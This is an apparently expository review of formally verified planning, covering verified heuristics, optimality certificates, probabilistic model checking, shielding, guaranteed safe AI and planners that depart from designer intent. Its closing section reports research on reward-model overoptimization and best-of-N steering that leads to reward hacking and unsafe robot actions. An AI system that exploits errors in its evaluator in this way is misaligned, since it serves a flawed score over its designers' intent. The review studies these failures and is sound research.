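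For Sokoban, the agent's heuristic uses tables of distances between squares. LeanPlan checks that each finished table has the properties that the proof relies on, for instance that a single move never lowers a distance by more than 1, so the agent did not have to prove that the program computing the tables is correct. If the check fails, LeanPlan replaces the table with zeros, which weakens the heuristic but keeps it admissible.

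### How many tasks LeanPlan solves

Pereira and his co-authors tested LeanPlan on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and three they designed themselves. Nobody had published the new domains, so the language model could not have seen them in public training data. It produced an accepted heuristic for each of the thirteen domains. On average, the agent tried about ten versions per domain, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30.

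Each planner had 300 seconds and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table compares LeanPlan with Scorpion's recommended configuration, which uses saturated cost partitioning.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floor painting | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
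| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| **Competition domains (of 900)** | **221** | **281** |
| Orrery (aligning coupled wheels) | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns (moving water between tanks) | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing (arranging qubits on a chip) | 7 | 22 |
| **New domains (of 270)** | **51** | **67** |

Spanner accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition tasks, but LeanPlan still leads by 209 to 191 without it. The comparison favors Scorpion in one respect, because Pereira and his co-authors chose its time settings partly based on their results on the competition tasks. But LeanPlan had an hour of preparation for each domain, while Scorpion computes its heuristic from each task alone. That preparation adds little time per task when there are many tasks from the same domain, but is wasteful for a single task. The researchers also ran the agent only once per domain, so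 it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

The checks rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, all from Cisterns. These count as unsolved, although Scorpion solved one of them. The agent had only 20 training tasks for this domain, none of which violated the assumptions. A more varied set might have led it to a more general heuristic.

LeanPlan's advantage was largest on big tasks. Of the 900 competition tasks, 595 had more objects than any training task in their domain. LeanPlan solved 53 of these, leaving 91% unsolved, while Scorpion solved 13.

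A proof of admissibility makes A*'s answers trustworthy but does not reduce the number of states it has to expand. The heuristic in the elevator example was only one action too low, but Helmert and Röger found in the same domain that even an error that small can force A* to examine exponentially many states. To solve much larger tasks optimally, the agent would have to find almost exact heuristics, or LeanPlan would need other techniques such as symmetry reduction.

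LeanPlan's guarantee also has smaller gaps. It covers only tasks in which every action costs 1, and it does not cover claims that a task has no plan. LeanPlan uses 2⁴⁰ in place of infinity and discards any state with an estimate that high, so it could in principle miss a plan with more than a trillion actions. When a search finds nothing, LeanPlan therefore reports that it found no plan, rather than that none exists.

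### Certificates for individual plans

Most planners are large programs that nobody has proved correct. Even if the algorithm is optimal, a bug in the code can produce a suboptimal plan. A planner can output a certificate of optimality with each plan for an independent program to check, which avoids the need to verify the whole planner. A bug in the planner may then lead to a rejected certificate, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false claim.

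VAL can check a plan's validity from the plan alone, but checking optimality also requires evidence that no other plan costs less. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) proposed two ways to provide this evidence.

One way to certify that a plan is optimal is to add a budget to the task. To certify that 6 is the optimal cost of a delivery, the planner limits the total cost to 5 and proves that the modified task has no plan. Tools for certifying that no plan exists were already available, but the modified task can be far harder than the original. With sixty light switches to turn on, A* with the standard LM-cut heuristic finds the optimal plan after expanding 60 states, but needs more than 10¹⁸ expansions to prove that 59 actions are not enough.

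The other way is to derive lower bounds step by step. Suppose a non-goal state has two possible actions. One costs 6 and leads to a state whose remaining cost to the goal is at least 2, and the other costs 4 and leads to a state whose remaining cost is at least 5. Reaching the goal from the original state must then cost at least min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8. A certificate combines such steps until they give a bound for the initial state.

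Mugdan and her co-authors tested these step-by-step certificates on 1,827 benchmark tasks, giving the planner 30 minutes per task and the checker four hours per certificate.

| | A* without a heuristic | A* with the heuristic hᵐᵃˣ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without certificates | 700 | 793 |
| Tasks solved with certificates | 620 | 652 |
| Certificates verified in time | 607 | 558 |

Producing a certificate made the planner about ten times slower on average. No certificate was wrong, and all failures were due to time or memory limits.

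The heuristic helped A* solve more tasks, but fewer of them had a verified certificate. Whenever A* leaves a state unexpanded because its estimate is too high, the certificate has to prove that the estimate is a true lower bound. Searching without a heuristic needs no such proofs. The planner that is best at finding optimal plans may therefore not be the best at certifying them.

### Proof logging

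*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* proposes a more general kind of certificate. It contains a statement φ about pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost spent to reach it. To show that no plan costs less than B, the certificate includes proofs of three lemmas:

- φ is true of the initial state with cost 0.
- If φ is true before an action, it is also true afterwards, with the action's cost added to c.
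- φ is false for every goal state with a cost below B.

No plan can cost less than B, because φ would be true at the start of such a plan and remain true after every action, but it would have to be false at the end.

For the delivery task, B is 6. A suitable φ is that the cost so far, plus the handling (loading and unloading) still to do, plus the parcel's remaining road distance, is at least 6. At the start, the sum is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. Loading the parcel adds 1 to the cost and removes 1 from the remaining handling. Driving adds the length of the road to the cost and shortens the remaining distance by at most that length, so the sum never falls below 6. At the goal, no handling or distance remains, so the cost is at least 6.

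A checker needs these statements in a precise language. Pseudo-Boolean constraints are linear inequalities whose variables can only be 0 or 1. If c₂, c₁ and c₀ are the binary digits of the cost, then "the cost is at least 6" becomes

4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ ≥ 6

Each new inequality follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, such as adding two together or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. VeriPB, a checker already used for many other optimisation problems, can verify these proofs.

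A* can write most of the proof while it searches, a technique called proof logging. B is unknown until A* finds a plan, so the log contains placeholders that A* fills in at the end. In the finished certificate, φ covers each state that A* expanded, paired with any cost at least as high as the one at which A* reached it. It also covers the state-cost pairs that the heuristic rules out. The heuristic must supply part of the proof, and the paper shows how to do this for hᵐᵃˣ and pattern databases. A pattern database can reuse most of its proof for every state because the same table applies to all of them.

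According to the paper's analysis, logging slows down pattern databases, and A* itself, by at most a constant factor. The paper does not establish such a limit for hᵐᵃˣ. For every state that A* evaluates with hᵐᵃˣ, the proof must cover each action, and for some actions this takes time proportional to the number of facts. The paper has no experiments, so the actual slowdown is unknown. Its proofs also do not cover cost partitioning, which Scorpion's recommended configuration and the methods of Phung and colleagues and Barral and colleagues all use. For now, the guarantees of these planners depend on the correctness of their code.

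A certificate proves only the lower bound on cost, so the plan can come from any source. If a language model wrote a delivery plan of cost 6, VAL could confirm its validity and cost, and the certificate above would prove it optimal. Finding the certificate would still take most of the computation.

A mistake in the theory behind the certificates would be more serious than a bug in one planner. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) therefore formalises that theory in a proof assistant. The proofs show that a valid certificate guarantees the bound and that a completed run of A* yields a valid certificate. Language models wrote the proofs; Traytel guided them through the first part, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help.

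### Verifying the planner itself

If researchers prove that the planner's code is correct, its answers need no certificates. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) gives such a proof in Lean for A* and several admissible heuristics. Formalising the 1968 optimality proof revealed the unstated assumption that, until A* finishes, every optimal path contains a state A* has not closed. The assumption is true, but it needed its own proof.

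An AI prover named Aristotle wrote about a fifth of the 10,377 lines. It proved without help that several heuristics are admissible, but it failed seven times on hᵐᵃˣ and succeeded only after Behnke and his co-authors split the argument into two parts.

The resulting planner is correct but extremely slow. It lists every conceivable state before it starts and sorts its whole list of open states after each expansion. An elevator task with 12 yes/no facts took 11 seconds, and one with 18 facts crashed it. Behnke and colleagues wrote the code to make the proofs easy, and they expect to make it faster.

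LeanPlan's search also has machine-checked proofs, and it is far more efficient. Without a useful heuristic, LeanPlan solved 162 of the 1,170 tasks and Scorpion solved 166. On the competition tasks that both solved, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's. Verification need not make a planner much slower, because Lean checks the proofs in advance and the planner never runs them.

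### What still has to be trusted

Every one of these guarantees depends on some software that nobody has verified. For LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues list the following:

- the parser, which reads the PDDL files
- the Lean definitions that express what PDDL means
- Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs
- Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn the verified program into one that a computer can execute

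If the parser misread an action's effects, LeanPlan would find an optimal plan for the wrong task, and all its proofs would still be correct. The planner by Behnke and his co-authors relies on an external program for parsing and grounding. Certificates remove the need to trust the planner, but the checker must encode the original task correctly. With the budget method, the checker would not detect an error in adding the budget, because it receives only the modified task.

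Checking the finished plan with VAL, which has its own parser, can catch some of these errors. In the LeanPlan experiments, VAL accepted every plan, and for each task, all the planners that solved it found plans of the same cost. This makes a serious bug unlikely, though several planners could still implement PDDL incorrectly in the same way.

No proof or certificate can confirm that the PDDL files describe the world correctly. LeanPlan's checks caught the faulty floor-painting task because the task contradicted an assumption in the proof. They would not detect a level crossing missing from the van's route, because the delivery task is consistent without it.

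## Policies proved correct by formal methods

Policies for actions with uncertain outcomes can be proved optimal, as classical plans can. Given an MDP and a requirement written in formal logic, a probabilistic model checker computes the highest probability of satisfying the requirement under any policy, and can also return a policy that achieves it. Engineers use these tools on communication protocols, chip designs and maintenance schedules, often to find the highest probability that something goes wrong.

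### From a requirement to equations

Users often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: q is true at some point, and p is true until then.

Suppose a van can be in a village, in a garage or at a house. From the village, the main road takes it to the house with probability 0.7, and otherwise it breaks down and ends up in the garage. On the back road, both probabilities are 0.5. After a repair the van returns to the village, and at the house it stops for good. The owner wants a delivery with at most one breakdown:

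F house ∧ ¬F(garage ∧ X F garage)

The second half rules out visiting the garage and then visiting it again later.

The three states do not record how often the van has broken down, so the model checker translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the sequence of states and stores what matters for the requirement. Here it records whether the van has made 0, 1 or at least 2 garage visits. It does not need to record whether the van has reached the house, because the van never leaves once it arrives. The checker then forms the product, which pairs every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton. The van succeeds if it reaches (house, 0) or (house, 1).

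The maximum probability x(s) of reaching such a target follows from three rules:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a target.
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a target.
- Otherwise, x(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · x(s′).

After one breakdown, a second would violate the requirement, so x(village, 1) = max(0.7, 0.5) = 0.7. The garage leads straight back to the village, so x(garage, 1) is also 0.7. At the start,

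x(village, 0) = max(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = max(0.91, 0.85) = 0.91

The best policy takes the main road and satisfies the requirement with probability 0.91. Without the limit on breakdowns, the van would reach the house with probability 1.

A policy for the product can choose different actions in the same place, depending on what has already happened. For example, a van that must visit a shop and then a house may have to turn left at a junction the first time and right the second.

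Other requirements, such as G F depot (the van keeps returning to the depot), concern behaviour that never ends. For these, the checker finds end components, which are sets of states that a policy can stay inside forever while moving between all of them. The end components that satisfy the automaton become the targets, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

### Why value iteration can stop too early

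Value iteration can solve the equations for reachability probabilities by starting from 1 at the targets and 0 everywhere else. Tools traditionally stopped it once a round changed no value by more than a small threshold. With discounting, a small change implies a limited error. Reachability probabilities are not discounted, so the error can be large even when the change is small.

Suppose a van is waiting at a level crossing. Each minute, there is a 0.001 probability that the crossing opens and the van makes its delivery, and a 0.001 probability that the engine fails for good. Otherwise nothing changes. Delivery and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of delivery is 0.5. Value iteration estimates it as 0.001 after one round and 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.001 = 0.001998 after two. The second round changes the estimate by less than 0.001, so a program with a stopping threshold of 0.001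 stops there and returns about 1/250 of the true probability.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, describes a small model with two chains of 20 states, in which most moves have a 50% chance of sending the agent back to the start. The minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching the goal are 1/3 and 2/3, but with the old stopping rule, two leading model checkers, Storm and mcsta, both returned 0.247 for the minimum and 0.500 for the maximum. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem also affects practical benchmarks.

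Switching to another algorithm did not solve the problem. In theory, linear programming can find the exact probabilities in polynomial time, and policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, is also exact. But most implementations round their numbers, and all of those eventually gave wrong answers as the chains grew longer. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct answers but was slower.

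### Interval iteration

Interval iteration adds a second sequence of values that approaches the answer from above, so the true value always lies between the two sequences. The upper sequence starts at 1 in every state except those where failure is certain. At the level crossing, the upper bound is 0.999 after one round and 0.998002 after two. The lower bound is then still only 0.001998, and the wide gap shows that the answer is still very uncertain. Each round multiplies the gap by 0.998. After 3,451 rounds it is below 0.001, with bounds of about 0.4995 and 0.5005.

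The upper bound can get stuck above the true value if the model contains end components. Suppose the van could also stay parked in the village. The value of that action is the village's value, so an upper bound of 1 would stay at 1 after every update. The model checker therefore first merges each end component into a single state and removes the useless loops.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, give a machine-checked proof that, after this preparation, the gap is at most ε after

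⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉ · I rounds

Here η is the smallest transition probability in the model, and I is a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final state. For the level crossing, η = 0.001 and I = 1, which gives 6,905 rounds for ε = 0.001, about twice as many as needed. With η = 0.5, I = 20 and the same ε, the formula gives about 145 million rounds. Most models converge much faster in practice.

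The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. To handle rounding errors, the program by Kohlen and colleagues rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true probability stays between them. They proved this property for the low-level code. They ran the program on 49 benchmark problems with between a million and 100 million states, requiring the bounds to differ by less than 10⁻⁶. It was about as fast as unverified versions, and no run reached the ten-minute limit. These times exclude building the model and merging its end components, and the code for those steps is still unverified.

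### The size of models that tools can check

PRISM and Storm are two of the best-known probabilistic model checkers. PRISM's input language has become the standard way to describe models, and Storm is usually among the fastest tools. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on a children's board game in which the players must pick 16 pieces of fruit from four trees before a raven takes five steps. Four faces of a die each show one type of fruit, the fifth lets the player choose any fruit, and the sixth moves the raven. The model has 22,469 states. Storm computed the best policy's probability of winning, 0.6314, in 0.015 seconds by value iteration and 0.24 seconds by policy iteration.

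The number of states is only a rough guide to running time. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of an attack on Bitcoin, with 11,475 states. Storm built it and merged equivalent states in under three seconds, which left 7,551. Storm's own algorithm for the main question had produced no result when it was stopped after two minutes, but mcsta, which uses a different algorithm, finished in 13 seconds.

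Model checkers can reduce state explosion when the model has regularities. Merging states that behave identically shrinks the board game by 95%. Storm can also store the game's 44,954 transitions in a decision diagram, a compressed graph, with 946 nodes. If a tool has to list every state, 27 independent yes/no facts are enough to produce more than 100 million states.

### Reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis is useful when the probabilities are unknown or even a small risk is unacceptable. It treats the environment as an opponent and constructs a controller that satisfies the requirement whatever the environment does. If a level crossing is shut half the time at random, a van that keeps trying will get through with probability 1. But an opponent could keep the crossing shut forever, so a synthesised controller would take the direct road.

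The usual method translates the formula into an automaton and solves a game on the product of that automaton and the model. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that, in the worst case, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential arises because the automaton may need a state for every combination of the formula's parts, roughly 2ⁿ for n parts. This automaton can guess what will happen later, which a controller cannot do. A version without guesses may need a state for every set of the original automaton's states, or about 2^(2ⁿ) states. That is 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

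Every algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some formulas, and this limit does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Checking an MDP against an LTL formula also takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case, but only polynomial time in the number of states. Most practical formulas are short, so the size of the model is often the bigger obstacle.

### Shielding a learned policy

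Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses synthesis only for safety and leaves everything else to learning. A program first finds the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. It starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe and repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could take the agent outside the remaining set, so the agent must choose another.

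Suppose an electric van's battery holds 5 units of energy and a delivery round uses 2 or 3. At the depot, the van can recharge or start a round. The shield blocks new rounds when the battery has fewer than 3 units left. Without the shield, a learned policy that started a round with 2 units would run out of power whenever the round took 3. The shield works however bad the policy is, so it can protect the van during training.

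The shield guarantees safety only in the model. If cold weather raised consumption to 4 units, the shield would still let the van set off with 3. It also does not guarantee that the policy performs well. A policy that always recharges never triggers the shield, but it makes no deliveries. The shield may even exclude the policy with the highest reward, because it blocks a round when the van has 2 units left, even if a round uses 3 only once in a million times. Some later shields instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

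Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, point out that a shield may also invalidate any guarantees the learned policy already had, because it blocks some of the policy's actions. Building a shield requires a model of everything that could make an action unsafe. In an earlier version of this work, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the team rejected shields for its own test environment because the necessary models would have been too large.

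### Verifying neural policies

Fixing a policy removes the choices from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse. Volk and colleagues analysed the best policy for winning a board game this way and found that it picks all the game's cherries in time with probability 0.773. A policy that maximises only the chance of picking the cherries in time succeeds with probability 0.912. The same method works for a neural network if a program can run the network in every state, which is feasible for 22,469 states but not for every possible camera image.

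Other methods analyse the network directly. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if this is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which a solver can check exactly. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. They also built a solver, Reluplex, that skips many of the patterns, and used it to verify properties of 300-unit networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These proofs cover single decisions, so proving that two aircraft never collide also requires a model of how they move after each decision.

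Delgrange and colleagues use a third approach, in which the agent learns a small model that a program can check. Their agent has to cross a building full of moving adversaries. The map of the rooms is known, but what happens inside each room is available only through a simulator. The method has three stages:

1. For each direction of exit, train a policy that leaves a room that way while avoiding danger. At the same time, train a neural network that maps the detailed states to a much smaller set of abstract ones, and learn the transition probabilities between these.
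2. Run the simulator and estimate how far the abstract model's predictions are from what actually happens.
3. Build a small MDP in which each action is a choice of exit, and solve it to decide which policy to use in each room.

The size of the final MDP does not grow with the number of states inside a room. However, the planner has to track which door the agent entered through, because the best exit can depend on it.

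The guarantee rests on the transition loss L, the average difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next abstract state. If V is the policy's true value from the start and V̄ is its value in the abstract model, then

|V − V̄| ≤ L / (ξ · (1 − γ))

where 1/ξ is the average length of an episode. Nobody can compute L exactly, but a sample gives an upper limit on it that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

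The bound is valid but far too loose to be useful here. The values lie between 0 and 1, but with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, even a loss of 0.001 would give a bound of 5. The estimated losses were between 0.32 and 0.78, so the bound is at least 32 whatever the episode length. Part of the problem is that the team estimates L as 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Even a perfect model of a coin toss would have an estimated loss of 0.5, although its true loss is 0.

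The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound about how accurate the models were. The team tested the controller in a grid world and in a version of the video game Doom, with 30 runs for each setting.

| Environment | Rooms | Adversaries | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 life | 9 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 3 lives | 9 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
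| Grid, 7 lives | 49 | 47 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, the predictions were close, even when the team added adversaries without retraining. In the grid world, they were about 2 to 760 times too high. Delgrange and colleagues call these predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the measured value and the success rate, which is a generous standard. The controller is still an achievement, because a standard reinforcement learning method struggled to learn the nine-room grid.

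### Requirements that no finite sample can settle

The values in the table are much lower than the success rates because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal after 458 steps counts for only 0.01. Maximising the probability of ever reaching the goal would seem more natural than maximising a discounted value. In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such objectives from a limited number of samples without prior knowledge of the environment.

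Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers. Each pull of the first lever opens a door with probability p, each pull of the second locks it for good with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. An agent that always pulls the first lever eventually gets through with probability 1, while one that always pulls the second never does. If p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens in 10,000 practice pulls, and the agent can then only guess which lever opens the door. More practice would help with this machine, but for any fixed number of pulls, a small enough p makes it just as likely that nothing happens.

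Now suppose the agent has to open the door within 100 pulls. If p is one in a million, even the right lever has only about a 0.0001 probability of success, so choosing the wrong one lowers the agent's chances by at most that much. Yang et al. showed that guarantees from finite samples are possible for exactly those LTL formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the ditch" have no such fixed number, so neither can have these guarantees.

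The theorem applies when the transition probabilities are unknown and could be arbitrarily small. If the agent knew that p was at least 0.001, then 2,995 pulls of one lever would have a 95% chance of revealing what it does. Delgrange and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting, but their planner then no longer maximises the probability of success.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build high-stakes AI systems around formal guarantees. The framework needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

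The main argument for proving policies correct is that tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. The Go program KataGo, for example, withstood a known adversary but not a retrained one. A proof covers every state in the model, including those an attacker would look for. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI that produced the policy, as long as the proof checker is sound. AI is also making proofs easier to produce, as LeanPlan shows.

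Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that the proofs are about models, and that nobody has accurate models of the settings where powerful AI would be most dangerous. No existing model precisely describes the bodies and societies that an AI system would affect by designing drugs or persuading people. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because nobody knows how to formalise "the system harms no one" in the way they can easily formalise "the battery never runs out on the road".

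The proposal addresses the first problem by including uncertainty in the model itself. For the board game, Volk and colleagues replace each die probability of 1/6 with a range from 5/36 to 7/36, and use Storm to look for a policy that does well for every combination of probabilities within those ranges. The players are then guaranteed a winning probability of at least 0.43, compared with 0.63 for an exactly fair die. If the die favoured them as much as the ranges allow, they could reach 0.80. These small errors in the model affect the chance of winning more than how well the players choose their fruit.

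This guarantee holds even when the probabilities are slightly wrong, but it does not cover events that the modeller left out. If the raven could sometimes take two steps at once, the lower bound of 0.43 might be false. Learning the model from data, as Delgrange and colleagues do, could reveal such events if they occur often enough in the sample. But their bounds are still too loose to certify anything, and their data came from a simulator, which is itself a model.

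Recent progress has improved verifiers more than world models or specifications. Formal guarantees are already practical for a battery controller or a communication protocol, where engineers can measure the important quantities and state what counts as failure. The objection is much harder to answer for a general-purpose AI system that acts among people.

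## When planners depart from what their designers wanted

A planner can fail its designer in three ways. Suppose the owner of a delivery van wants customers to receive their parcels in good condition. She gives the planner the goal at(parcel, house), a map and the cost of each road.

- The *specification gap* is the difference between what the designer wants and the stated objective. A driver who leaves the parcel out in the rain achieves the goal just as well as one who hands it over.
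- The *optimisation gap* is the difference between the stated objective and what the planner optimises in practice. A planner that runs out of time may return a plan of cost 7 when there is one of cost 6.
- The *model gap* is the difference between the planner's model and the world, such as a level crossing missing from the map.

A proof that a plan is optimal, or that a policy meets a specification, closes only the optimisation gap. It does not rule out flaws in the objective or the model. If either is flawed, a planner that optimises more thoroughly can end up further from what its designer wanted.

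### Planning with a short horizon

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. If it turns left, it earns 1 and the run ends. If it turns right, it earns nothing for two steps, then earns 10 on the third and the run ends. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so it turns left. Its objective and model are both correct, but in practice it maximises the reward over the next two steps instead of the total reward.

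The usual remedy is a leaf-evaluation heuristic, which adds an estimate of later rewards to each state where the lookahead stops. Claude Shannon proposed this for chess in 1950. If the heuristic gives the corridor an estimate of 10, the planner turns right.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compare this with a less obvious remedy, which is to give the agent a different reward from the one its designer cares about. They call the choice of that reward the optimal reward problem:

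R* = argmax over R of E[ designer's total reward, if the agent plans with R ]

The best reward depends on how the agent plans. At the junction, a bonus of 2 for entering the corridor is enough to send the two-step planner right, because it now finds 2 on the right and 1 on the left. After one step, the reward of 10 is two steps away, so the planner finds it without the bonus.

Every leaf-evaluation heuristic L is equivalent to a changed reward of a particular form. If R_O is the designer's reward, the equivalent reward is

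R_L(s, a, s′) = R_O(s, a, s′) − L(s) + γL(s′)

Along a path of H steps, the L terms in the middle cancel, leaving the designer's reward plus γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀). The heuristic adds the same γᴴL(s_H) at the end of the path, and L(s₀) doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every path from the current state. But many rewards have no equivalent heuristic. A heuristic must add the same amount to any two paths with the same length, start and end, while a reward can be higher for one than the other.

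A reward can compensate for a planner's errors at any step of a simulation, whereas a heuristic can adjust only the value at the end. A planner that computes every outcome within its horizon exactly gains nothing from this extra freedom, because the true values V* at the leaves already correct its only error. Sparse sampling and UCT also make errors higher up in the tree. In a maze with pits, for example, UCT's early simulations often fall into a pit, which lowers the average value of a route that a careful agent could follow safely.

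Sorg and colleagues tested this in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits, where agents learned a reward or a heuristic from experience. With 100 UCT simulations per decision, agents with learned rewards behaved close to optimally at every lookahead tested, from 1 to 15 steps. Agents with learned heuristics did worse, and they performed more poorly with a lookahead of 15 than with 5. The mazes were tiny, though, and the agents stored a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. They also learned from the designer's own reward, so the method can narrow the optimisation gap but not the specification gap.

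A reward that suits a limited planner can mislead a stronger one. Suppose the planner at the junction now looks 20 steps ahead, without discounting, and can step back out of the corridor. It can collect the bonus of 2 repeatedly, so its best plan is to walk in and out of the corridor and leave the 10 until last. Because it makes a new 20-step plan after every move, it never collects the 10. A reward of the form R_L avoids this, since it subtracts the 2 whenever the agent leaves the corridor. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that any policy optimal for such a reward is also optimal for the original.

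### How search finds the errors in an evaluation

Many approximate planners use a learned evaluation to choose between options. The greedy-policy bound limits the loss if the evaluation is nearly right in every state, but training usually makes errors small only on average. A search that compares many options tends to pick ones the evaluation overrates.

Suppose every option is worth 0 and the planner's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options then appears to be worth about 1.5 on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse. The planner loses nothing here, because all the options are equally good, but it expects a reward it will not get.

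More search can still help when the options differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, half the apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of 10 options appears to be worth 2.2 but is worth 1.1, and the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 4.6 but is worth 2.3.

When bad options are common among those with the highest scores, the true quality of a planner's choice falls as it compares more options. Suppose the estimates are exact, except that one option in 1,000 is a trap that looks worth 5 but is really worth −10. A planner that compares 10 options gets about 1.4 on average. A planner that compares 1,000 will probably find a trap and choose it, so its average is about −5.1.

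Language models show the same pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the original model's score rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and picked the one the imitation scored highest.

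Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in robot planning. One task was to open a drawer with a simulated robot arm. The planner started from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At every step, it generated 256 random variations on that policy's next 20 actions, simulated them and scored them with a learned evaluator. It then averaged the variations, giving higher-scoring ones more weight, and carried out the first action. To search harder, the planner put more of the weight on the top scores. It used the exact simulator as its model, so there was no model gap.

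| Drawer task | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy without a planner | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, evaluator from 500 simulated labels | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| Hard search, evaluator from 500 simulated labels | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Gentle search, evaluator from 300 human labels | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, evaluator from 300 human labels | 216 | 0 of 20 |

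Each label compared two short clips of the robot. The evaluator trained on human labels agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, more than any other evaluator in the study, but it led to the worst plans. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 pairs that the person had found too close to call. The planner has to make this kind of close comparison because the 256 plans are all variations on the same actions.

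The evaluator trained on 500 simulated labels judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own 256 options had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore did not reveal the problem, much as KataGo's results against normal opponents had not revealed its weakness. In a window-opening task, however, more search improved the true return with every number of labels tested.

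Search can exploit errors in a model of the world in the same way. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose several short action sequences, then chose between them using a simulator with deliberately introduced errors. Sometimes the planner chose an unsafe action even though the simulator predicted the violation, because the score gave equal weight to safety and progress, and progress outweighed the violation. This is a specification problem. At other times the simulator failed to predict the violation, which is a model problem.

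Safety violations that the simulator did not predict became more common as the planner searched more. In one test, Khattar and colleagues kept only the actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most predicted progress. The chosen action was unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. No filter that relies on the same simulator can remove these choices, because the simulator predicted that they were safe.

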